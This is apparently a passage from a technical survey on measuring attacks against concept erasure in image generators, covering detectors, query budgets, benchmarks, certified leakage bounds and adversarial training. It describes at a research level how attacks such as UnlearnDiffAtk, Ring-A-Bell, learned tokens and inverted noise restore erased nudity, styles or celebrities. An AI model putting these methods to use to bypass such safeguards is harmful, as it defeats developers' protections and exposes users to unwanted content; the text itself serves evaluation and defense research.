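An attack success rate depends on which prompts evaluators choose, how many attempts they allow and which detector they use to judge the images. These choices can change the rate more than the choice of attack does. For one attack on models erased with ESD, the reported rate is 76% with one detector and 5.6% with another.

### One evaluation from start to finish

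The nudity test that Zhang and colleagues ran with UnlearnDiffAtk on ESD follows the usual pattern.

1. The team takes 142 nudity prompts from I2P, along with the random seed and guidance scale that I2P stores for each.
2. The attack finds a few tokens to add to the front of each prompt.
3. The erased model draws an image from the longer prompt, using the stored seed and scale.
4. NudeNet, a nudity detector, checks the image.
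5. The team counts the prompts that produced nudity and divides by 142.

The count was 108 of 142 prompts, or 76%. It includes 29 prompts that worked without the attack, although the paper says the team had confirmed that the erased models could not draw the target content from the unmodified prompts. Removing those 29 from both the count and the total gives 70%, and removing them only from the count gives 56%. Anyone who compares papers has to check which of these rates each one reports.

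### The I2P prompts

For *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues collected the 4,703 prompts in I2P ("inappropriate image prompts") from real users of image generators. The prompts fall into seven categories, including sexual content, violence and illegal activity, and few use offensive language. The team wanted to test how often a model generates such content when the user hasn't plainly asked for it. When they prompted Stable Diffusion with the word "body" and the name of a country, NudeNet found explicit nudity in 35% of images on average across 50 countries, and in more than 75% for Japan.

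I2P is therefore a realistic test of ordinary use, but it is less suitable for measuring attacks. An attack can succeed just by making a vague prompt more explicit, as Ring-A-Bell did on the original model.

Few attack papers use the whole collection. The number of nudity prompts they use ranges from 95 for Ring-A-Bell to 361 for P4D on ESD, and the teams chose them by different rules, so the success rates aren't directly comparable.

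When Zhang and colleagues ran the plain prompts on ESD with random seeds instead of the stored ones, the average nudity rate fell from 20.4% to 14.0%. They suggest that new seeds may break the pairing between a prompt and its original noise. An evaluator who ignores the stored seeds will probably measure a lower no-attack rate, which would make the attack's added effect look larger.

An average over prompts can also hide a few that nearly always work. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) therefore gives two scores for each model: the probability of an inappropriate image, and the expected maximum over 25 prompts. Suppose one prompt in twenty always produces the target concept and the others never do. The average is 5%, but a user who tries 25 random prompts has a 72% chance of hitting at least one that works. The second score varied widely between models with safeguards,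 which the paper attributes to outlier prompts that still often worked.

### Detectors and their mistakes

Different concepts need different detectors. NudeNet detects exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score, and the evaluator chooses the minimum score that counts as a detection. Q16, a classifier built on CLIP, detects a broader range of inappropriate images. Zhang and colleagues used it for 756 prompts about violence and 727 about illegal activity. For Van Gogh's style, they trained an image classifier on WikiArt, a collection of paintings, to distinguish 129 styles. For objects, they used a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For celebrities, many papers use a face recogniser released by GIPHY.

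Many other concepts, such as cartoon characters, have no such classifier. For these, *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. The benchmark shows it three images of the concept from the original generator, then an image from the erased generator, and asks it to reason about whether the concept is present. On pictures whose content was already known, the main judge, InternVL, was right 83.2% of the time for Disney characters and 82.5% for art styles. A second model, Qwen, scored 85.1% and 76.1%. The paper gives the GIPHY recogniser's accuracy as 98%.

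An accuracy of 82.5% may sound adequate, but it is a problem when the concept is rare. Let $p$ be the true share of images that show the concept, $r$ the share of those that the detector finds, and $f$ the share of other images that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

$$m = r\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

Suppose a developer has erased a painting style completely, so $p = 0$, and the judge is wrong equally often on images with and without the style, so $r = 0.825$ and $f = 0.175$. The measured success rate is then 17.5%, entirely from false alarms. A measured rate of 30% would correspond to a true rate of (0.30 − 0.175) / (0.825 − 0.175), or 19%. False alarms therefore distort results most for the best defenses, because those leave the fewest real successes.

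The error rates can also change from one erased model to the next, because each produces its own kind of substitute image. When Xiang and colleagues attacked their own VisualErase model after erasing Taylor Swift, the GIPHY recogniser counted eight images from three attacks as successes, but the team saw no recognisable likeness in any of them. Their ImageNet classifier also labelled fishing scenes, blurred objects and generic fish as tench, so they did not report rates for that class. Zhang and colleagues also used an ImageNet classifier to measure a 36% success rate for tench on ESD, so some of those successes may be other fish.

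### The same attack with two nudity detectors

Xiang and colleagues had similar trouble with NudeNet, which flagged blurred patches, male torsos, clothed people, armour and puppets. For their main nudity results, they used LlavaGuard, a vision-language model designed for safety checks. They ask it whether explicit anatomy is recognisable and, separately, whether the image as a whole is a nude. For each question, the margin $m$ is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". An image counts as a success only if

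$$m_{\text{anatomy}} \ge 1.0, \quad m_{\text{whole}} \ge 1.64, \quad \text{and} \quad (m_{\text{anatomy}} \ge 2.5 \;\text{ or }\; s \ge 0.70)$$

where $s$ is NudeNet's highest confidence for the relevant body parts. NudeNet thus still decides the cases in which LlavaGuard is only moderately sure. Male chests, underwear and swimwear don't count, and neither does anatomy that the model has blurred beyond recognition.

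The table shows success rates in per cent for both detectors, with NudeNet's threshold at 0.45.

| Attack | Original, NudeNet | Original, new judge | ESD, NudeNet | ESD, new judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 35.6 | 21.2 | 2.5 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 96.8 | 70.5 | 50.5 | 20.0 |
| P4D | 100.0 | 40.7 | 69.0 | 3.5 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 100.0 | 39.8 | 76.1 | 5.6 |
| Concept Inversion | 32.4 | 3.5 | 74.7 | 46.5 |
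| TINA+ | 100.0 | 42.4 | 86.4 | 39.0 |

With NudeNet, the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk on ESD is the same as in the original attack paper. The drop to 5.6% therefore comes from the new judge and its stricter definition of nudity, not from a weaker attack.

The other differences in protocol are smaller. Xiang and colleagues count a prompt as a success if either the plain or the attacked version works, much as Zhang and colleagues do when they include successes from before the attack. The number of prompts seems to vary within the new table. For UnlearnDiffAtk, ESD's 5.6% fits 8 of 142 prompts, but the original model's 39.8% fits 47 of 118. This variation makes comparisons between rows less exact, but it could not produce a gap of 70 percentage points.

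Deciding which figure is closer to the truth is harder. Xiang and colleagues chose the judge's thresholds using 83 labelled images. It flagged 15 of the 19 explicit images in that set and none of the others. If it also misses a fifth of ESD's explicit images, the true rate is about 7% instead of 5.6%. The judge may make more errors on new images, because the team tested it on the same images they used to set its thresholds.

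False alarms like those on VisualErase can't account for the whole difference. With UnlearnDiffAtk, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 VisualErase cases (30.5%), while the new judge flagged none. If NudeNet had the same false alarm rate on ESD and missed no nudity, the formula above would still give a true rate of 66%. For 5.6% to be correct, NudeNet would have to flag about three quarters of the cases without nudity.

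That seems unlikely, because human reviewers in the earlier P4D paper rejected only 5 to 7% of the flagged images from ESD, whereas P4D's success rate on ESD falls from 69.0% to 3.5% under the new judge. Most of the disagreement is probably about partial nudity, which the reviewers accepted and the new rule excludes. Even the original model produces images that meet the new standard for only 35.6% of plain nudity prompts. Schramowski and colleagues point out that a professional artist and a four-year-old child need different limits, and the same applies to detectors. The strict rule makes sense for a developer who wants to prevent only explicit images, but a service for children would also want to detect less explicit ones.

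The choice of detector also changes which attack seems most dangerous. NudeNet puts UnlearnDiffAtk well ahead of Ring-A-Bell on ESD, and the new judge puts it well behind. Concept Inversion, which learns a new word, still recovers explicit images from ESD in 46.5% of cases, so the strict standard doesn't show that ESD is safe. (It is unclear why the same attack scores only 3.5% on the original model.)

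The choice of detector also affects how VisualErase ranks. With NudeNet, its attack success rate under UnlearnDiffAtk is 30.5%, worse than three older defenses at 13 to 25%. With the new judge, its rate is zero and it ties for first place. The team published both sets of results, but it had an interest in which detector was used. Independent human labels for the disputed images would be much more convincing than either detector.

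### Baselines and equal budgets

An attack's success rate means little without the rate at which the erased model produces the concept when not attacked, measured with the same prompts, seeds and detector, as UCE's results for Van Gogh showed. Running the attack on the original model, as Ring-A-Bell did, also helps.

A fair comparison also gives every method, including the baseline, the same number of attempts and counts successes by the same rule. The BEAP tests had no baseline with as many attempts as the attack. In their random-seed control, Zhang and colleagues generated several images per prompt but averaged the results, which gave a rate of 14.0%. The rate would have been higher if they had counted a prompt as a success when any of its images showed nudity.

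Mansi and colleagues measured the effect of the query budget in September 2026. They attacked three SD-Turbo models from which sexual content had been erased by ESD, UCE and TraSCE (which steers sampling without training). They used MMA-Diffusion, P4D and Ring-A-Bell with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, and ran five random seeds for each budget.

| Erasure method | Success with 100 queries | Success with 10,000 queries | Top of the range across seeds |
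|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| UCE | 0% | 65% | 80% |
| TraSCE | 0% | 60% | 80% |

All three models appeared completely safe at 100 queries. Attack success rates were still rising at 10,000 queries, so the last column does not establish an upper limit.

A simple model shows how a rate can rise like this. If each query independently succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ queries is

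$$1 - (1 - q)^N$$

If each query independently succeeds with probability $q$ of about one in 9,500, the chance of at least one success is 1% after 100 queries, 10% after 1,000 and 65% after 10,000, close to the results for UCE. For ESD, with $q$ at one in 120,000, the chance is 8% after 10,000 queries and 57% after 100,000. An attacker who makes many more queries than the evaluator did could therefore succeed against a model that passed every test.

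The paper doesn't say which attack produced which curve, how the team combined the three attacks, or how the budget enters the success rate. The rate is usually defined as the share of adversarial prompts that work, so testing more prompts of the same quality would not raise it. The team presumably either spent the extra queries on better prompts or counted a search as successful if any query worked. The results support the general point about budgets better than they support the exact percentages. Mansi and colleagues use the results to argue for a certified upper bound on leakage.

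### Why one run is not enough

Results in this experiment varied widely between seeds, and the spread grew with the budget. If ESD's 8% is an average of five runs and the highest was 20%, the other four averaged 5%. A single run could have given a figure more than twice the average, or one well below it. A difference of a few points between two erasure methods, measured with one seed each, is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

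Small prompt sets add further uncertainty. Many style tests use 50 prompts. Even if all 50 fail, the true success rate could be nearly 6%, because a rate that high would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. This estimate applies only if the prompts are a random sample of those an attacker might use. Attackers look for prompts that work, so a better search could succeed more often.

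### Attacks adapted to the defense

An attack should also account for how the defense works. Old prompts may fail on a new erasure method simply because they targeted a different model. An adapted attack searches again on the new model, and tries another kind of input if the defense protects only text. Researchers can use the M-ErasureBench benchmark (Weng et al.) to compare fixed and adapted attacks on the same erased models.

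It covers ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The targets are ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. For each class, the team generated 150 reference images with the original model from five short prompts and 30 seeds. It then tried three kinds of input:

- plain prompts and prompts from Ring-A-Bell,
- new words learned from the reference images by Textual Inversion, and
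- starting noise that the team found by running the sampler backwards from a reference image.

For learned words and inverted noise, the team ran the search either on the original model, as an attacker without the erased weights might, or on the erased model itself. The table gives the percentage of images in which GroundingDINO, a model that finds objects from a written description, detected the erased object. The rows for inverted noise use an empty prompt.

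| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Word learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Word learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Noise found on the original model | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Noise found on the erased model | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

For comparison, the detector found the object in 96.1% of the original model's images from plain prompts.

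The results for Receler best show why it matters to adapt an attack to the model being tested. Neither Ring-A-Bell's prompts nor words learned on the original model did better than naming the object, so a benchmark limited to these tests would have found no weakness. Learning the words on Receler itself raised the success rate to 56%.

Even a small change to a fixed attack can alter its success rate. When Weng and colleagues added slight random noise to the reference images before learning words on the original model, the rate rose from 41.2% to 74.0% for ESD and from 35.7% to 54.2% for UCE, but barely changed for Receler. They attribute the increases to the noise shifting the meaning of the learned word, which may then lie in a part of the embedding space that the edit didn't reach.

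The rates for inverted noise are the highest but the hardest to interpret, because inversion may be able to reproduce almost any picture. The rate in the last row is very close to the original model's 96.1%, as expected if inversion simply copied the reference images. UCE's high rate with noise from the original model is also unsurprising, since UCE's edit should hardly affect an empty prompt.

The averages don't show how much results differ between classes. After erasure with Receler, plain prompts still produced automobiles in 50.7% of images but dogs in only 2%. Weng and colleagues suggest that automobiles are harder to erase because they vary so much in appearance. The benchmark also includes IRECE, the team's own defense, which disturbs the relevant part of the image during sampling.

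### What the benchmarks cover

M-ErasureBench tests several kinds of attack on a few simple objects. Other benchmarks cover more concepts or more side effects, but fewer kinds of attack.

UnlearnCanvas (2024) contains images and prompts in 60 artistic styles and also covers object erasure. In their comparison of benchmarks, Moon and colleagues report that it tests attack resistance and compute use but has only one prompt per concept. Mansi and colleagues found its prompts so formulaic that they had a language model paraphrase them first. They describe Six-CD, a 2025 benchmark, as organised around unsafe content, artistic styles and celebrities, although its name suggests six categories.

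The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark has much more varied prompts. It covers ten celebrities, ten styles, ten characters or other kinds of intellectual property, and three kinds of unsafe content. It leaves out everyday objects because its developers consider a concept like "car" too general to be a realistic target. Each concept has 16,000 prompts. A language model lists attributes relevant to the concept and then writes about 10,000 prompts that combine them. Another 5,000 are translations of 1,000 of these prompts into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese, and the last 1,000 come from Ring-A-Bell.

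The benchmark tests side effects more thoroughly than attacks. For example, it checks whether erasing Mickey Mouse also removes Minnie Mouse by picking the 100 dictionary words closest to the target according to CLIP and testing whether the model can still draw them. It also tests whether images still show the rest of a prompt when the target concept disappears. Moon and colleagues compared seven erasure methods and found that none was best in every respect. But the attack test uses Ring-A-Bell, which needs only the public text encoder, so it doesn't adapt to the erasure method under evaluation.

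Papers also run their tests with different code and settings. To address this, *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides an open-source library with a common interface for twelve erasure methods and nine measures. One measure is the success rate of plain I2P prompts, and three are the success rates of the Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and P4D attacks. The other five cover image quality, agreement with the prompt, and retention. All the methods run on Stable Diffusion 1.4 except SLD, which uses its own variant.

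| Benchmark | Target concepts | Erasure methods | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Unlearning Benchmark | 33, in four categories | 7 | Ring-A-Bell |
| M-ErasureBench | 10 object classes | 3 | Ring-A-Bell, learned words, inverted noise |
| eval-unlearn | Nudity on the leaderboard; users can add others | 12 | Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion, P4D |

A shared library makes it much easier to repeat a test, but does not by itself make the test fair. The default settings in the eval-unlearn library follow common conventions or the original papers, so different attacks may get very different budgets unless the user changes the defaults. None of its built-in measures uses learned words or chosen starting noise, although users can add their own measures. Its public leaderboard compares all twelve methods on nudity. The library's paper says the leaderboard reveals significant trade-offs between erasure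 and image quality, but gives no scores to support this.

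## Statistical upper bounds on leakage

When every prompt in a random sample fails, this limits only the average success rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 independent trials without a failure are enough to rule out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence. An attacker who needs only one working prompt could still succeed, because an average rate below 1% is compatible with a few prompts that always work.

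Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how easily a sample misses prompts that leak a secret. They planted secrets in language models and ran all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set for each secret, so they knew which ones leaked it. At least one prompt leaked the secret in 30 combinations of secret and model, and a random sample of 256 prompts would miss every leak in about 41% of those combinations.

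Feng and Stiller use the word "certify" only for a limit that holds for every prompt in a stated set. Anyone can quickly check that a given prompt leaks, but they prove that deciding whether no prompt in the set leaks is co-NP-complete in general, which means that no one knows an efficient method for it.

Mansi and colleagues propose a weaker but much more practical guarantee for erased image generators. Their certificate gives an upper bound, with 99% confidence, on the probability that the target concept appears when embeddings are drawn at random from a defined neighbourhood of the concept.

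### The neighbourhood and the pipeline

In symbols, the certificate bounds

$$p^* = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\;\xi}\bigl(O(g(x,\xi)) = 1\bigr)$$

where $x$ is a text embedding drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $\xi$ is the sampler's random noise, $g(x,\xi)$ is the image that the erased model generates, and $O$ is a perfect judge of whether the image shows the concept. The general definition allows embeddings to move in several directions from a starting prompt, up to a distance $r$. The experiments use a single direction and 600 starting prompts per concept, so the neighbourhood consists of 600 short line segments. An embedding in SDXL-Turbo has 157,696 numbers, which leaves nearly all of the space outside it.

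No perfect judge exists, so the pipeline uses two trained classifiers.

1. A linear probe learns to distinguish embeddings of prompts that contain the concept from embeddings of neutral prompts. Its weights give a direction $\hat d$ of length 1.
2. The steering step moves a prompt's embedding along this direction by a random amount $s$, to $x - s\,(x\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$.
3. An embedding classifier checks whether the moved embedding still contains the concept. If not, the steering has failed.
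4. The erased model draws an image from each embedding that passes, and an image classifier looks for the concept in it.

All three learned parts are logistic regressions. Each trains on its own 800 prompts with the concept and 800 neutral ones.

In the earlier two-number example, a bridge in Van Gogh's style had the embedding (2, 4), and the second number carried the style. With $\hat d = (0, 1)$, steering by $s$ gives (2, 4 − 4s). Suppose the embedding classifier recognises the style whenever the second number is at least 2, so the boundary is at $s = 0.5$. A steering distance of 0.45 gives (2, 2.2), which the classifier still recognises, so this embedding goes on to the image model. At 0.55 the embedding is (2, 1.8), and the attempt fails.

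Mansi and colleagues sample the distances near each prompt's own boundary, so the pipeline mostly tests embeddings with a faint trace of the concept. An edit aimed at the concept's name may miss these embeddings, but they may also be too weak to make any model produce the concept.

### Where the sample sizes come from

The certificate relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to fall below the true average. If $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are independent and lie between 0 and 1, with true mean $\mu$ and sample mean $\hat\mu$, then

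$$\Pr(\mu - \hat\mu \ge \epsilon) \le e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

Setting the right side equal to an acceptable chance of error $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

For a margin of 0.005 and an error chance of 0.001, the number of samples needed is 6.908 / 0.00005, or 138,156. For a margin of 0.015 and an error chance of 0.004, it is 5.521 / 0.00045, or 12,270. The team uses the first setting for measurements on text embeddings, which take little compute, and the second for measurements that need images. Halving a margin would take four times as many samples.

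Hoeffding's inequality gives a needlessly loose upper bound when the measured rate is close to zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) instead uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact limit for yes-or-no outcomes, to bound how often a language model leaks information in response to one fixed prompt. If 12,270 independent images contained no detections, the Clopper–Pearson limit would be 0.045%, compared with Hoeffding's 1.5% at the same confidence.

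### The theorem and its worked example

The proof begins by splitting leakage into two cases. Let $F$ be the event that steering fails and $L$ the event that the image shows the concept. Then

$$P(L) = P(F)\,P(L\mid F) + P(\neg F)\,P(L \mid \neg F) \le P(F) + P(L \mid \neg F)$$

because $P(L \mid F)$ and $P(\neg F)$ are at most 1. The first replacement treats every failed steering attempt as if it had leaked. The proof then substitutes measured rates for the two remaining probabilities, and adds each classifier's error rate and the sampling margins. Four measured quantities could each be too low by more than their margin. The chance that at least one of them is can't exceed the sum of the four separate chances, which is 1%.

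Mansi and colleagues work through the calculation for violent content in the original SDXL-Turbo, before any erasure, with 714 starting prompts.

| Quantity | Measured | Margin | Chance of error | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed steering | 0.268 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 138,156 |
| Embedding classifier's error rate | 0.134 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 138,156 |
| Concept detected in image | 0.158 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 12,270 |
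| Image classifier's error rate | 0.137 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 12,270 |

The two leakage terms, 0.268 and 0.158, add up to 0.426. The classifier errors and the four margins add another 0.311, so the bound is 0.737. With 99% confidence, the model produces violent images from at most 73.7% of the sampled embeddings.

Only 0.158 of this total comes from images that the classifier flagged as violent. Most erasure methods do not modify the text encoder, so they would not change the steering failures or the embedding classifier's errors. If such a method removed violence completely and the image classifier's error rate stayed the same, the bound would still be 0.579.

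Part of this looseness is avoidable. The split into two cases works for any event, so $F$ could mean that the embedding classifier rejected the embedding. The team observes rejections directly, so the bound would no longer include the classifier's error rate and would fall to 0.598. Generating an image from every sampled embedding, including the rejected ones, would also remove the 0.268 for failed steering, because the detection rate would then estimate $P(L)$ itself.

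### Results for six erasure methods

The team computed the bound for six erasure methods and compared it with the success rates of MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and, on SD-Turbo only, P4D. Among the six methods, SSD weakens the weights that matter most for the target concept, and CoGFD was designed to erase combinations of concepts. Each cell in the table gives the highest attack success rate, then the certified bound, both in per cent. An asterisk marks cases in which an attack's success rate exceeded the bound.

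| Method | SD-Turbo: styles | SD-Turbo: unsafe | SD-Turbo: celebrities | SDXL-Turbo: styles | SDXL-Turbo: unsafe | SDXL-Turbo: celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation | 38.4 / 39.5 | 27.9 / 28.9 | 6.9 / 10.5 | 23.1 / 29.9 | 15.7 / 16.8 | 16.7 / 31.9 |
| ESD | 60.0 / 63.7 | 19.4 / 20.8 | 40.0 / 55.2 | 11.4 / 28.2 | 20.1 / 54.6 | 10.8 / 54.2 |
| MACE | 50.2 / 42.7* | 25.0 / 21.9* | 15.0 / 53.6 | 10.8 / 50.1 | 36.9 / 32.5* | 11.2 / 21.3 |
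| SSD | 38.3 / 54.6 | 46.7 / 71.1 | 13.3 / 65.2 | 43.9 / 46.6 | 42.7 / 69.9 | 25.2 / 54.2 |
| UCE | 2.5 / 5.1 | 48.3 / 49.2 | 3.4 / 5.3 | 20.4 / 25.9 | 30.8 / 30.9 | 31.2 / 50.8 |
| CoGFD | 5.4 / 8.2 | 18.9 / 19.5 | 8.6 / 9.5 | 15.3 / 15.1* | 46.6 / 48.0 | 25.5 / 31.7 |

The bound exceeds the success rate of every attack in 32 of the 36 cases. Mansi and colleagues report that it exceeds the attack success rates by 16.2% on average. Compared with only the strongest attack in each case, the average excess is about 11 percentage points.

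Computing a certificate takes 25 minutes on an A100, less time than running MMA-Diffusion or P4D. It is this fast because the Turbo models need only four denoising steps here. At the 2.2 seconds per image reported for ESD on ordinary Stable Diffusion, generating the 12,270 images would take seven and a half hours.

### Whether a high bound reveals hidden leakage

An upper bound should normally be higher than an estimate, so the excess may not be residual risk that attacks had missed, although Mansi and colleagues interpret it that way. A bound of 100% would exceed the result of every attack on every model but would be uninformative. In 15 of the 32 cases, the excess is smaller than the four percentage points that the sampling margins alone contribute.

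The team would need a lower bound to show that leakage exists. In the SDXL-Turbo example, the image classifier flagged 15.8% of images. Subtracting its error rate of 13.7% and the two image margins of 1.5 points each gives a number just below zero. By this method, the measurements that produced an upper bound of 73.7% are also compatible with no violent images.

Comparing erasure methods is more informative. If the same probe and embedding classifier were used for every method, steering failures and text-side errors should be roughly equal across methods that don't change the encoder. Since UCE's bound for celebrities on SD-Turbo is 5.3%, these errors could add only a little to each bound, and most of ESD's 55.2% would have to come from the images, either from detections or from the image classifier's mistakes. This somewhat supports the team's view that celebrity erasure with ESD leaks more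 than the attacks found.

However, the lowest SD-Turbo bounds are puzzling. The reported accuracies are 94.2% for the embedding classifier and 93.1% for the image classifier, so their error rates and the margins alone add up to 16.7%, but five of the bounds are below that, the lowest at 5.1%. Either the classifiers were far more accurate for those concepts than reported, or the published bounds leave out part of the error term.

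### The average and the worst prompt

Mansi and colleagues write that their bound holds "uniformly over the concept neighbourhood", but their definition of $p^*$ averages over the embeddings drawn from it. A certificate with a limit of 5% would be correct even if one embedding in a hundred made the erased model generate a Van Gogh every time.

In *ProTIP*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) estimate how often random typing errors leave a text-to-image model's output essentially unchanged. They argue that this probability is more useful than knowing whether any harmful change exists, since large models nearly always have one and every application accepts some risk. Measuring an average is reasonable for typing errors, because users don't choose them to cause harm. The average offers much less protection against an attacker, who searches for the worst prompt rather than drawing from the developer's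 distribution.

### 600 prompts or 138,156 embeddings

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples, but each of the 600 prompts supplies about 230 of the 138,156 embeddings. Mansi and colleagues defend this reuse of prompts in their appendix. They draw a new steering distance each time and new sampler noise for each image, and they note that the inequality does not require different prompts or identical distributions.

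The defense works if the 600 prompts are treated as fixed, in which case the certificate covers the average over the neighbourhoods of those prompts. The defense doesn't support a claim about concept-related prompts in general, because embeddings that share a prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If one prompt describes a scene that the erased model can't draw, all 230 of its embeddings may fail.

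A theorem by Janson, for which Pelekis, Ramon and Wang (2015), in *Hölder-type inequalities and their applications to concentration and correlation bounds*, give a new proof, shows how much this could matter. For dependent variables, Hoeffding's bound becomes

$$e^{-2n\epsilon^2/\chi^*}$$

where $\chi^*$ measures how entangled the variables are. If they fall into equal groups, with dependence only inside a group, $\chi^*$ is the group size. Dividing by it leaves the number of groups, so 138,156 embeddings count as about 600 samples. In the SDXL-Turbo example, with its 714 prompts, the four margins would grow from 0.04 to about 0.26 in total and the bound from 0.737 to about 0.96.

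Even this calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but the team generated each celebrity's prompts by having a language model rewrite a single template, "An image of" followed by the name, in thousands of ways.

### The four cases in which an attack exceeded the bound

Three of the four exceptions involve MACE. P4D exceeded MACE's bound for styles on SD-Turbo by 7.5 percentage points. For unsafe content, Ring-A-Bell exceeded MACE's bound on SD-Turbo, and MMA-Diffusion did so on SDXL-Turbo. The fourth exception is CoGFD with styles on SDXL-Turbo, where the difference was only 0.2 percentage points.

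Mansi and colleagues attribute these cases to prompts that hardly make sense and have no clear connection to the concept, so the probe's steering direction may miss them. They consider such prompts unrealistic and suggest training the probe on adversarial prompts. They also note that the unsafe-content averages cover only three concepts, compared with ten styles and ten celebrities, so one unusual concept can shift them.

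The team's explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same attacks also tend to produce gibberish in the 32 cases where the bound was higher. The exceptions don't contradict the theorem, since it limits an average over steered embeddings and the attacks search for prompts that work. But they show that a developer can't treat the certified figure as a ceiling on attackers' success. An attack that writes readable prompts, such as BEAP, would test the explanation well. If it also exceeded the bound on these models, incoherent wording could not be the reason.

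## Training the model against its own attacks

An attack that restores an erased concept gives the developer a new input to erase, so several defenses run an attack during training, erase whatever it finds, and repeat. The idea comes from adversarial training, in which developers make image classifiers more robust by training them on deliberately misleading images.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, set this out as a problem with two levels. (Most of the team had also worked on UnlearnDiffAtk.) With a retention term included, it reads

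$$\min_\theta \; \ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\,\ell_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \quad \text{where} \quad c^* = \arg\min_{c' \in N(c)} \ell_{\text{attack}}(\theta, c')$$

The inner problem, on the right, is the attack, which keeps the weights $\theta$ fixed and searches a neighbourhood $N(c)$ of the target prompt for the input $c^*$ that best restores the concept. The outer problem keeps $c^*$ fixed and changes the weights until $c^*$ no longer restores the concept, while the retention term, with weight $\gamma$, penalises changes to other content. The search has to run again after each update because the new weights may have a different weak point.

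### Two rounds on a small example

In the earlier two-number example, UCE left the matrix at (0.2, 0.3). The target phrase at (1, 0) now gives 0.2 instead of 0.8, and the preserved word at (0, 1) still gives 0.3. The shortest embedding an attacker could use to get 0.8 again is (1.23, 1.85).

In the first round, the developer adds this embedding to the list of things to erase, with 0.2 as its desired output, and solves the least-squares problem again. Two numbers can't meet all three requirements exactly, so the solution is a compromise, (0.075, 0.113). The attacker's embedding now gives only 0.30, but the embedding (3.27, 4.90) now gives 0.8. In the second round, the developer adds that embedding to the list too.

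| Stage | Matrix | Output for the preserved word | Shortest embedding that gives 0.8 | Its length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After UCE | (0.200, 0.300) | 0.300 | (1.23, 1.85) | 2.2 |
| After round 1 | (0.075, 0.113) | 0.113 | (3.27, 4.90) | 5.9 |
| After round 2 | (0.027, 0.041) | 0.041 | (9.09, 13.64) | 16.4 |

Each round of training blocks one embedding that restores the erased concept but leaves a longer one that still works. Only the matrix (0, 0) would block them all, and it would also erase the preserved word. The rounds can still protect a real model, because a text encoder doesn't produce arbitrarily long embeddings, so there may be no prompt that produces one long enough to work. An attacker who feeds vectors directly into the image model doesn't face that limit.

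### Solving both levels with a formula

This example is a miniature of RECE, a method from 2024 that builds on UCE. It looks for the embedding $c'$ whose outputs across all the edited key and value matrices $W_i$ come closest to the original outputs for the target phrase $c$:

$$\min_{c'} \sum_i \lVert W_i c' - W_i^{\text{old}} c\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c'\rVert^2$$

Like UCE's own problem, this has an exact solution:

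$$c' = \Bigl(\lambda I + \sum_i W_i^T W_i\Bigr)^{-1} \sum_i W_i^T W_i^{\text{old}} c$$

RECE then erases $c'$ with another UCE edit and repeats the procedure. The $\lambda$ term keeps $c'$ short, which protects other content. In the example, $\lambda = 0.13$ halves the embedding to (0.62, 0.92), which gives 0.4 rather than 0.8. Erasing this milder attack leaves the preserved word at 0.22, compared with 0.11 without the penalty. Neither finding $c'$ nor erasing it involves generating images, so the method takes little more computation than a few UCE edits.

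RECE's search looks only for embeddings that reproduce the old keys and values. Those embeddings will bring back the picture, but others may as well, by producing different keys and values that the later layers still turn into the concept. This would explain why RECE resisted UnlearnDiffAtk but not freely learned words in the tests by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues.

### Adversarial training of the text encoder

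Zhang and colleagues' AdvUnlearn runs the actual image model in both the inner search and the outer update. The inner search learns a free vector that is placed in front of the target prompt, starting from a new random point each time. It uses P4D's loss, which compares the erased model's noise prediction with the original model's. The outer update applies ESD's loss to the resulting prompt.

Combining the two directly worked badly. The table gives the percentage success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk for nudity. The team computed FID on 10,000 COCO captions.

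| Method | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 100 | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24 | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial prompts | U-Net | 43.48 | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79 | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52 | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13 | 19.34 |

Adversarial prompts cut the success rate by 30 percentage points but badly damaged ordinary images. To repair this, AdvUnlearn adds a retention term that compares the new and original models' noise predictions for harmless prompts:

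$$\ell_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \tilde c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, \tilde c, t)\rVert^2$$

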